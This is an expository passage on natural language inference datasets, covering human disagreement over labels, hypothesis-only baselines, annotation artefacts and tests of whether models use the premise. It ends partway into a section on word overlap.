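Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked crowdworkers to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, for 61,597 SNLI pairs. The workers moved a slider that allowed finer distinctions near 0 and 100%, and the researchers averaged two or three ratings per pair. These are the results for five hypotheses that SNLI labels neutral, all written for the premise "A man is singing into a microphone":

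| Hypothesis | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium | 0.6% |

SNLI also labels "The kid is playing in a baseball game" as entailed by "A boy hits a ball, with a bat", though raters judged it only 78% likely. No value of t fits both the game and the song, because a threshold of 78% or lower makes the song an entailment and a higher one makes the game neutral. Relevance doesn't explain the difference, since singing into a microphone obviously makes it more likely that a man is performing a song.

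The labels do follow probability on average. The mean rating was 93% for entailment, 43% for neutral and 2% for contradiction. Some of the overlap is also noise, because each example's average comes from only two or three ratings. When Chen and colleagues collected a new set of ratings, its correlation with the first set was 0.70, where 1 would be perfect.

But the way people wrote SNLI probably explains some of it. For the nine pairs in ten that nobody else labelled, the label records only which kind of caption the writer was asked for. A worker asked for one that "might be true" could write "A man performs a song" without noticing that it was almost certainly true.

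When more people label an item, they largely agree on some items and remain split on others. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items on which only three of the original five labels had agreed. Workers chose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither. They first had to pass a test on items that nearly everyone labels the same way, and they received corrections on such items as they worked.

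The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. In one item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five labellers chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In another, someone sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he saw Adrin preparing to fire them. The old label was neutral, but 94 of the new labels were entailment, even though people also cock pistols to frighten someone. On a third item, about whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", the new labellers split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

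People can disagree about a label because they apply different thresholds to the same estimate of how likely the hypothesis is, or because their estimates differ. A shared threshold would resolve only the first kind of disagreement.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that the latter is common. They showed about 500 pairs from five datasets to 50 raters each, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They rescaled each rater's answers so that someone who always used the ends of the slider would not appear to disagree with the others. If raters differed only by random error, their ratings for a pair should form a single peak. The ratings for 20% of the pairs had a substantial second peak, and held-out ratings generally confirmed the extra peaks. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something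 has to be forceful, and about whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be right. The ratings were not pure probabilities, because the middle of the slider stood for "consistent with but not necessarily true", but two groups at different points on the scale still disagree about more than where one label ends and the next begins.

Such disagreement grew with longer premises, although they might be expected to reduce it by removing ambiguity. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Raters mostly agreed that "boating" leaves "picnicking" open. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed with neutral. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which may account for part of the increase.

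### Separating mistakes from real disagreement

Some labels are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators relabel 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators read all the explanations, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation.

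In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently because they misread cents as dollars, and later withdrew the label. Another chose contradiction because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5, as if those were the only possible prices. That annotator also withdrew the label, but two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. The remaining two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum, and they kept that label.

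By this test, 38% of the items had at least one error. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some increase was to be expected, because the procedure deletes labels that the annotators who gave them no longer defend. The average number of labels per item, which is more informative, fell from 1.76 to 1.50. These items were already disputed, so the average for MultiNLI as a whole is presumably lower.

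The remaining disagreement may still come from personal thresholds. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write the error in a label as β + ρ + σ, where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency and σ is temporary circumstances, such as tiredness. They found evidence of all three in the VariErr labels. An annotator who demands near-certainty would have an unusual ρ, but so would one who is careless or who likes to answer neutral. Four annotators are also too few to show much about how thresholds vary among people in general.

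### What majority labels can teach a model

Even if every labeller used the same threshold, a model trained on their labels could learn which pairs fall on each side of it but not its numerical value. One model might give the song example a probability of 0.95 and require 0.97, while another gives it 0.60 and requires 0.70. If both rank all pairs in the same order and place the threshold at the same point in that order, they give identical labels. In general, for a probability P, a threshold t and any strictly increasing function g, P ≥ t exactly when g(P) ≥ g(t), so the labels are consistent with both the true scale and a stretched one.

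Majority voting also hides disagreement. Suppose that 60% of people would accept a certain kind of hypothesis as entailed and 40% would call it neutral. If five people vote on each pair, entailment wins 68% of the time, and with 101 voters it wins about 98% of the time. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs among pairs it can't tell apart, so training pushes the model's probability for entailment towards 68% or 98%, depending on the number of voters, rather than towards 60%, the share of people who would accept the inference.

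The share of people who choose entailment is also not the same as the probability that the hypothesis is true. Everyone could agree that the singing man is 95% likely to be performing a song and still split evenly over the label.

Chen and colleagues tested how well a model trained on labels could predict people's ratings of how probable a hypothesis is. They trained BERT on roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs, replacing each label with the average rating for that label. Its predictions clustered around the three averages and had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings. Training instead on 55,517 individually rated pairs, about a ninth as many, raised the correlation to 0.63, and training on both sets raised it to 0.66.

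The ChaosNLI labels allow a similar test of disagreement. Nie, Zhou and Bansal fine-tuned several models on SNLI and MultiNLI combined (more than 900,000 pairs). They then used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the models' three output probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. For distributions u and v with average m, it is √(½KL(u‖m) + ½KL(v‖m)), where KL(u‖m) is the sum of uᵢ log(uᵢ/mᵢ) over the three labels.

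| Compared with the 100 labels | SNLI items | MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each label | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| BERT (large) | 0.230 | 0.315 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| A second group of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

Two crowds of 100 people gave nearly the same distribution of labels, so the disagreement is a stable property of the items. The models' distributions were far from the human one, and on the MultiNLI items all nine models were slightly further from it than a guess of one third for each label. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least.

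Pavlick and Kwiatkowski got a similar result with BERT, even when they counted only pairs on which its top label matched people's. BERT had learned roughly how confident to be on each dataset, but not which pairs people would disagree about. They noticed that its uncertainty depended more on the dataset than on the pair. After training on RTE data it nearly always divided its probability among several labels, and after training on SNLI it usually put almost all of it on one.

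Larger models without NLI fine-tuning do better at this. Madaan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a few worked examples and read off the probabilities of the answer letters. All of these models came closer to the ChaosNLI distributions than chance or the 2020 models did. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, and the distance shrank steadily as the team pretrained two models of its own. Even the best models were much further from the 100 labels than a second group of people was. This suggests that ordinary text teaches a model something about where readers disagree. However, the largest Llama model has over a thousand times as many parameters as BERT, so size may matter as much as the kind of training.

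Fine-tuning seems to have helped with a different skill, matching the dataset's own labels. On the disputed items, RoBERTa agreed with the original majority label 75% of the time for SNLI and 67% for MultiNLI, while the largest Llama model, which is far bigger, agreed 65% and 64% of the time. RoBERTa's advantage may come from having learned where the labellers set the boundaries between labels, or from cues to the label in the items' wording.

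It isn't obvious that a model should give the most common human answer on such items. In one of Madaan's examples, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. Of 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. The original label was contradiction, so the Llama model that answered contradiction was marked correct, even though more people chose entailment.

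More recent work tries to generate the whole distribution of labels. In *EVADE* (2025), language models wrote explanations for the possible labels of an item and then judged which explanations were valid. Dropping the weakest explanations brought the remaining labels closer to the ChaosNLI distributions, but filtering past a certain point worsened the match. Presumably the stricter filter removed answers that many people would give.

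### Evidence from a writer's choice of words

A reader can use a sentence as evidence by reasoning from the fact that it is true or from the fact that someone chose to write it. Take the premise "Some soldiers were killed" and the hypothesis "Not all soldiers were killed". Suppose that no soldiers die in 80% of attacks of this kind, some but not all die in 15%, and all die in 5%. The hypothesis is then 95% likely before the reader sees the premise.

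If the reader learns only that at least one soldier died, the probability falls to 15/20, or 75%. If the reader also assumes that a writer always uses "some" when some but not all have died, and only one time in 20 when all have died, the probability rises to 15/15.25, or about 98%. So the premise counts against the hypothesis if the reader considers only its truth, but it meets both parts of the standard if the reader also considers the writer's choice of words.

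Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, tested which of these readings models adopt after training on MultiNLI. Their test set, IMPPRES, contains more than 25,000 pairs generated from templates. On pairs built around "some" and "all", 55% of BERT's answers fitted the reading on which "some" implies "not all", 36% fitted the strictly logical reading, and 9% fitted neither. BERT's answers fitted the "not all" reading more often when "some" was in the premise. This makes sense, since a writer who reports that all the soldiers died has not denied that some did.

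This tendency did not reflect a general grasp of how writers choose words. A reader who infers "not all" from "some" should also infer "not excellent" from "good", because in both cases the writer passed over a stronger word. But BERT treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and did the same with "or" and "and".

IMPPRES also covers presuppositions, things a writer takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so does "Did Jo's cat yawn?", although the question doesn't imply that the cat yawned. BERT always accepted presuppositions of this kind when the sentence was a plain statement. When the sentence was a question, a negation or a conditional, it still accepted them at least 80% of the time on the items where it also passed the control questions. It almost never accepted presuppositions about number. For example, "Both flowers that bloomed died" presupposes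 that exactly two flowers bloomed.

The success with questions and negations is less impressive than it looks. A much simpler model that added up word vectors, and so ignored word order, accepted those presuppositions at least 90% of the time. When Jeretič and colleagues changed the hypothesis to something unrelated, such as "Amy has a cat", no model reliably beat chance at labelling the new pair neutral. A model could accept the original presuppositions by linking "Jo's cat" with "has a cat", without representing what a writer takes for granted. BERT did label "Jo doesn't have a cat" a contradiction over 90% of the time, so it was not accepting every hypothesis about cats.

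MultiNLI contains very few such pairs. Three specialists in meaning examined 200 of its pairs, and at least two of them agreed on only 8 presuppositions and 3 implicatures. Only one of these was of a type that IMPPRES tests. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT knew the patterns from pretraining, and that MultiNLI's looser examples led it to treat them as valid inferences. If so, BERT got its knowledge of the patterns from pretraining and part of its standard of evidence from NLI training. This is plausible, but they didn't compare BERT with a copy trained on stricter labels, which would have tested it.

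### Everyday inference in newer models

Conditionals raise the same question about what a writer's words support. In logic, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" leaves open what happens if he doesn't, but most people take it to mean that he then won't be paid. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", however, suggests that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on such conditionals in four languages. When told that the lawn had not been mowed, people concluded more than 88% of the time that Paul didn't get the money. When told that John wasn't hungry, they answered 57% of the time that there was pizza.

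The models tended to apply one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the logical truth table and drew neither conclusion. Eight read every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer for the lawn sentence but wrongly implies that there is no pizza when the condition is false. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave the expected answer for 97% of the sentences like the one about the lawn and 17% of those like the one about pizza.

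The scoring was harsh on the logical models. The question was whether Paul got the money "based on what Mary says", and someone who replies that Mary's words don't settle it has made no mistake in logic, but the researchers scored any answer other than the expected one as incorrect. People were almost evenly divided about the pizza, so "incorrect" there means little more than "unlike a small majority". The results still show that many models of late 2025 applied a stricter standard than most people to sentences like the one about the lawn.

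Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, looked at a wider range of inferences, including many on which formal logic and ordinary judgement disagree. They tested 20 examples of each of ten patterns, six of which appear here:

| Inference | Acceptable in everyday reasoning | Valid in formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | yes | yes |
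| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | yes | no |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | yes | no |
| You are obliged to tell the truth. So you are obliged to tell the truth or lie. | no | yes |
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5. So if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. | no | yes |
| It is raining. So it is raining and it is cold. | no | no |

The four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were almost perfect on inferences marked yes in both columns. On inferences like the one about the blue car, their answers matched everyday judgement close to 0% of the time. The models treated "if" as the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false, so they accepted the inference even though the car has nothing to do with arithmetic. Under the two-part standard, they accepted a conclusion that meets any threshold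 by definition and ignored whether the premise was relevant to it. The everyday labels came from the researchers and annotators trained in logic, and ordinary people might dispute a few of them, but hardly anyone would accept the inference about the car.

Two of the reasoning models had a counterpart built from the same base model without the training in reasoning. When prompted to think step by step, the counterparts often matched everyday judgement more closely than the reasoning models did on patterns where that judgement departs from logic. Each pair shared its pretraining, so the later training probably changed which inferences the models accept. Ozeki and colleagues didn't study NLI training, but their result makes it more plausible that a model can learn a standard of evidence separately from its knowledge of the world.

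Instructions also changed the standard the models applied, though unevenly. The models could follow strict logic much more closely when the prompt asked for it. Prompts that asked for plausibility, relevance and common sense moved every model towards everyday judgement, but the two gpt-oss models' answers still matched formal logic about as often as common sense.

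## Predicting the label without reading the premise

Nobody who sees only the hypothesis "The milk has gone sour" can tell whether an unseen premise entails it. If a classifier labels such sentences much better than chance, their wording must contain clues to the label. The test for this has four steps:

1. Delete the premise from every training and test pair, and keep the hypothesis and its label.
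2. Train a new classifier, called a hypothesis-only model, on the shortened training pairs.
3. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test pairs.
4. Compare that with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

A high score by a hypothesis-only model counts against premise 3 of the argument from accuracy to knowledge, that models could not predict the labels by a simpler method. Such a model can't apply an evidential standard, because it receives no evidence.

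Two groups ran the test at about the same time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right, where the majority baseline is 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on matched pairs and 52.3% on mismatched ones, against baselines of about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on each of ten datasets:

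| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority baseline (%) | Hypothesis-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates such as "X was sentient" | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | School science questions and answers | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 57.3 | 62.6 |
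| FN+ | A program replaced a word of the premise | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | The premise with a pronoun filled in | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The gain was by far the largest on datasets where people had written hypotheses to fit a label. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%). The four datasets that showed no gain are the four smallest, each with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the network may have had too little data to learn from.

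### Giveaway words and where they come from

Both groups then looked for the words that gave the labels away. These are some of the clearest in SNLI:

| Label | Giveaway words | What writers probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Replaced a specific word with a general one, or an exact number with "at least" |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Added a detail or a reason that the caption leaves open |
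| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Denied the caption, put the people to sleep or turned the dog into a cat |

In the SNLI pairs that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists the phrases "going to" and "waiting for" as strong signs of a neutral label, because readers can rarely tell from a photo's caption what someone intends. A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label, since half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

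The way the captions were written explains most of why the label can be predicted without the premise. Workers wrote captions for many photos, and nothing rewarded them for being subtle. Flickr photos mostly show people doing things, so "The man is sleeping" is false of nearly all of them and takes no thought to write. Gururangan and colleagues also suspect that the example in SNLI's instructions influenced the workers. Its true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the best clues to entailment. Its possible, or neutral, caption had puppies running "to catch a stick", and workers added purposes to their own neutral captions.

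None of this makes any single label wrong. It is true, for example, that a sleeping man isn't driving a race car. The fault is in the collection as a whole, so a person checking pairs one at a time wouldn't notice it.

### Measuring how much a word gives away

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

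PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ] = log [ P(c | w) / P(c) ]

A PMI of zero means that the word doesn't change the probability of the label. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) gives word counts for a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs. The word "no" occurred 461 times in the hypotheses, 407 of them in contradictions, so P(contradiction | no) is 407/461, or 0.883. About a third of all pairs are contradictions, so the ratio is 0.883/0.333, or 2.65, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.97. The highest possible PMI with three equally common labels is log 3, or 1.10.

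A word that occurs once in the dataset always reaches that maximum, because it appears with only one label. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing PMI to keep such words from filling the list. A word seen once, in a contradiction, then has a PMI of log(3 × 101/301), which is less than 0.01. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues also smoothed their counts, and their published figure for "no" is 0.93.

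Each of the five words most typical of SNLI's contradictions appears in at most 3.2% of them, so the 67% accuracy must come from many small clues.

### Whether every correlated word is an artefact

Identifying artefact words by PMI requires an arbitrary cut-off. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed avoiding one by treating every word that is correlated with a label as an artefact. They argue that context can reverse the effect of any word. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually favourable, but a competent reader doesn't decide from that word alone, because the film may have been "less than amazing". They therefore argue that in a dataset meant to test understanding, each label should be equally likely given any single word.

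This gives a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of these are with one label, then with three labels

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n )

The word "no" has a z of 25 in the MultiNLI sample. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI and set a strict threshold, a z of about 5, to allow for so many tests. A word that occurs 50 times passes only if about 66% of its uses have the same label, but 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. The test therefore detects very common words that occur slightly more often with one label, which PMI misses. The clearest signs of the neutral label in SNLI were "to" and "for".

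Models learned some of these weak associations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave a network fine-tuned on SNLI one word at a time as its only input. On average, the network assigned entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to entailment than for the 50 least tied to it. One-word inputs are nothing like real pairs, as they admit, so the effect in a full sentence could be different.

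They also showed why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose two labels are equally common, and writers discard a share r of the sentences they think of in which a word goes with the "wrong" label. The word then goes with the "right" label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining sentences that contain it. If writers discard half, that fraction is two-thirds, however many sentences they write.

Eisenstein (2022) objected in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this definition of an artefact is far too broad. His example is the review "The pizza was amazing", where both "pizza" and "amazing" may be correlated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" doesn't. Only "pizza" is a spurious clue in the causal sense, because changing it doesn't change the right label. He also used a toy grammar to show that words are uncorrelated with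 labels only if several frequencies balance exactly, which almost never happens in real language.

Eisenstein's causal test is more sensible, but it doesn't settle which correlations are harmful in NLI. If a premise describes a running dog, changing the hypothesis from "The dog is sleeping" to "The dog is running" changes the correct label. So "sleeping" is a cause of the contradiction, but a model that answers contradiction whenever it sees "sleeping" has learned the wrong rule. Eisenstein makes a similar point about negation and concludes that nobody can say which correlations are harmful without knowing something about the task.

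Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing words is worthwhile. For example, a training set could label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Every word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the four word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. If pairs were balanced too, the model could still memorise longer phrases, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave it nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are useful. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model wouldn't learn this from data in which they are happy exactly half the time.

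### Background knowledge or traces of the writing

Poliak and colleagues said that a hypothesis-only model can still draw on background knowledge without seeing the premise. Its answers may be a legitimate part of understanding language if that knowledge is about the world, they wrote, but not if it consists of statistical quirks of the dataset.

Poliak and colleagues found examples of both. In SPR, their model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are could do the same. In FN+, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". The model had apparently learned to spot bad grammar. In samples of 50 that they checked, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared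 with 20% of those it correctly labelled not entailed.

SNLI's clues are mostly of the second kind, though the line is blurred. People in photos are usually awake, which helps make "sleeping" a good sign of contradiction. This is a fact about the world, but specifically about what people photograph, and a model could learn it from the labels without knowing anything else about sleep. Pretraining also adds little on SNLI. Without premises, BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, scores about 70 to 72%, only a few points more than fastText's word counts. The difference is larger on MultiNLI, where RoBERTa scores 62.0% and fastText 53.9%, and some of that difference could come from knowledge.

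Even a guess based on sound knowledge isn't the inference the task is meant to test. NIST's rule required that knowledge alone not entail the hypothesis. So a hypothesis-only score may be partly compatible with a model knowing things, but it can't support the claim that the model weighs evidence.

### Whether full models ignore the premise

Gururangan and colleagues thought that models trained on both sentences still largely relied on the hypothesis alone, though a classifier's success without the premise doesn't prove that they do. They divided the test pairs into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three networks trained on full pairs scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones.

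That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The hard pairs probably include a disproportionate number of ambiguous and mislabelled items. A model that relied on the same clues as fastText would have got every hard pair wrong, so the network's score of 72.7% suggests that it used the premise a good deal.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and chose test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the premise so that the label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. In one pair, a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the new premise she sits on the ox as it crosses the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is now entailed. A model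 that reads only the hypothesis would have to give its old answer. There were 50 pairs for each change of label:

| Original label | Label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | entailment | 90 |
| contradiction | neutral | 78 |
| neutral | contradiction | 78 |
| entailment | neutral | 76 |
| entailment | contradiction | 76 |
| neutral | entailment | 42 |

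The average is 73%, compared with 16% for a word-counting model that was given both sentences. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score warns that a full model might be ignoring the premise, but doesn't prove that it is.

They are less informative about the 42%. SNLI's neutral hypotheses are full of details and purposes that captions seldom mention, so RoBERTa had seen very few examples in which the premise confirmed such a detail or purpose. It may have kept predicting neutral because of this learned association. It may also have had a higher threshold for entailment than the two people who edited and checked the pairs.

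Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) got less reassuring results in a larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another randomly chosen pair. If the new premise is "The dog barked" and the hypothesis is "The other men were shuffled around", the model should switch to neutral because the two are unrelated. Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer between 47 and 82% of the time. On RTE data, the models that had learned the task did so at least 97% of the time.

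The comparison makes the RTE models look somewhat better than they are. RTE has only two labels here, entailment and non-entailment, so a model can't fail by answering contradiction whenever it sees "never". A model could also pass by checking whether the two sentences share words. But the MultiNLI result is hard to explain away, since a model that gives the same answer when all the evidence is removed can't have needed it. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because only 70% of its randomly matched pairs were neutral. Its captions are very similar and readers readily assume that both sentences describe the same scene, so a random premise often contradicts the hypothesis.

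They also showed that the habit is easy to remove. When they added randomly matched pairs, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data, the share of answers that one model changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on the ordinary development set stayed at 89.3%.

Unlike the fine-tuned models, GPT-3 changed its answer less often as it saw more labelled examples. The rate fell from 92.9% with no examples in the prompt to 62.0% with nine, although its ordinary accuracy improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorised part of the benchmark.

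### What a low score can miss

A dataset that defeats hypothesis-only models isn't necessarily clean either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made this point by ruining SNLI on purpose. They put one of three code words (A, C or E) in each premise and one of another three (B, D or F) in each hypothesis, so that the combination revealed the label:

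| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence. But a model that sees both sentences can get every label right from the two code words, without understanding any English.

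Real data contain weaker versions of this. BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise. With that noun, BERT solved 15% of the pairs it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. For example, given only "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered contradiction, because captions that mention a camera tend to describe people smiling at it. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact, since no person would accept "camera" as evidence, but it rests on a true fact about how people behave in front of cameras.

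### Attempts to write cleaner data

Gururangan and colleagues warned that the obvious remedy, throwing out the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right, creates new clues. If a filter removes the contradictions that contain "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" are neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a sign of those labels. The filter would also remove good examples, such as those that teach that a dog is an animal.

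A gentler method keeps the easy pairs but gives them less weight in training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a version that uses a hypothesis-only model to find the easy pairs. It raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. However, SNLI's test pairs contain the same clues as its training pairs, so that score couldn't show much benefit even if there was one.

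Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues changed the writing task instead. Professional annotators wrote 8,500 training pairs under each of several procedures, using premises from Wikipedia. The team then trained a RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses from each set.

| What the annotators did | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrote three hypotheses for a sentence, as for MultiNLI | 57.9 |
| Wrote three hypotheses for a whole paragraph | 48.3 |
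| Edited a similar sentence from Wikipedia | 45.1 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4 |

Editing a copy of the premise removed most of the clues, presumably because the three hypotheses start out with the same words and differ only where the label requires it. Accuracy with both sentences fell only from 84.8% to 82.9%, so noisier labels can't explain the loss of clues. But models trained on the cleaner datasets did no better when the team then trained them for other tasks.

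Hypotheses still contain clues to the label when their writers try to fool a model. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI combined with SNLI and MultiNLI. It scored 61.5% on ANLI's validation pairs when given both premise and hypothesis, and 53.2% when given only the hypothesis. The first score is lower because ANLI's writers were trying to fool models like RoBERTa, but the second is still about 20 points above chance.

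### When language models write the hypotheses

Language models now write much of the new training data, and without intervention they make the label even easier to predict from the hypothesis alone. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral were given the same instructions as SNLI's workers and wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. BERT trained only on the hypotheses scored between 86 and 96% on these datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

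Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI's. But the models repeated themselves far more than a crowd of 2,500 people does. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and the word "swimming" appears in roughly a third of its contradictions. Ten words were enough to label over 60% of the hypotheses in each generated dataset. Proebsting and Poliak also found that "Someone" and "catch", two words that signal the neutral label in Llama's hypotheses, came from the example in the prompt. People seem to have picked up "outdoors" from their instructions in a similar way.

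Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, tried to prevent this with strict rules. They had GPT-5.2 write pairs about Southeast Asian culture, such as one that depends on knowing that a Golden Pillow is a kind of durian. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words, and the rules banned words that had given away the label in a pilot and contradictions made by adding "not". A word-counting classifier and DeBERTa then tried to label every pair, and GPT-5.2 rewrote any pair that either model labeled correctly. Only 2.07% of 23,712 pairs passed the first round. Native speakers checked the final 2,160.

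A pair that passes this filter may still contain clues. Gururangan and colleagues warned that keeping only the pairs a classifier gets wrong can reverse old clues, and a model can still use a clue that reliably points to the wrong label. The filter must also have removed some pairs that DeBERTa labelled correctly for good reasons, because DeBERTa saw both sentences.

Researchers still use the older datasets with their clues intact. A RoBERTa model that Blanck and colleagues trained in 2026 scores 90.7 on SNLI, only 20.9 points more than a copy trained without premises. (The scores are macro F1, an average over the three labels that is close to accuracy when the labels are equally common.) The premise must account for at least those 20.9 points, and possibly many more, since the full model may also use the premise on pairs it could have guessed without it. On test pairs written by Llama 3.3,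 the same model scores 97.4, but the copy trained without premises scores 86.5.

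## Word overlap, and why test accuracy cannot show which rule was learned

Even a model that uses the premise might check only whether it contains every word of the hypothesis, and answer "entailment" if it does. This rule gives the right label for a MultiNLI pair with the premise "Finally she turned back to him" and the hypothesis "She turned to him". But it would also answer "entailment" for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", which is wrong because the doctor can visit the lawyer without the lawyer ever visiting the doctor.

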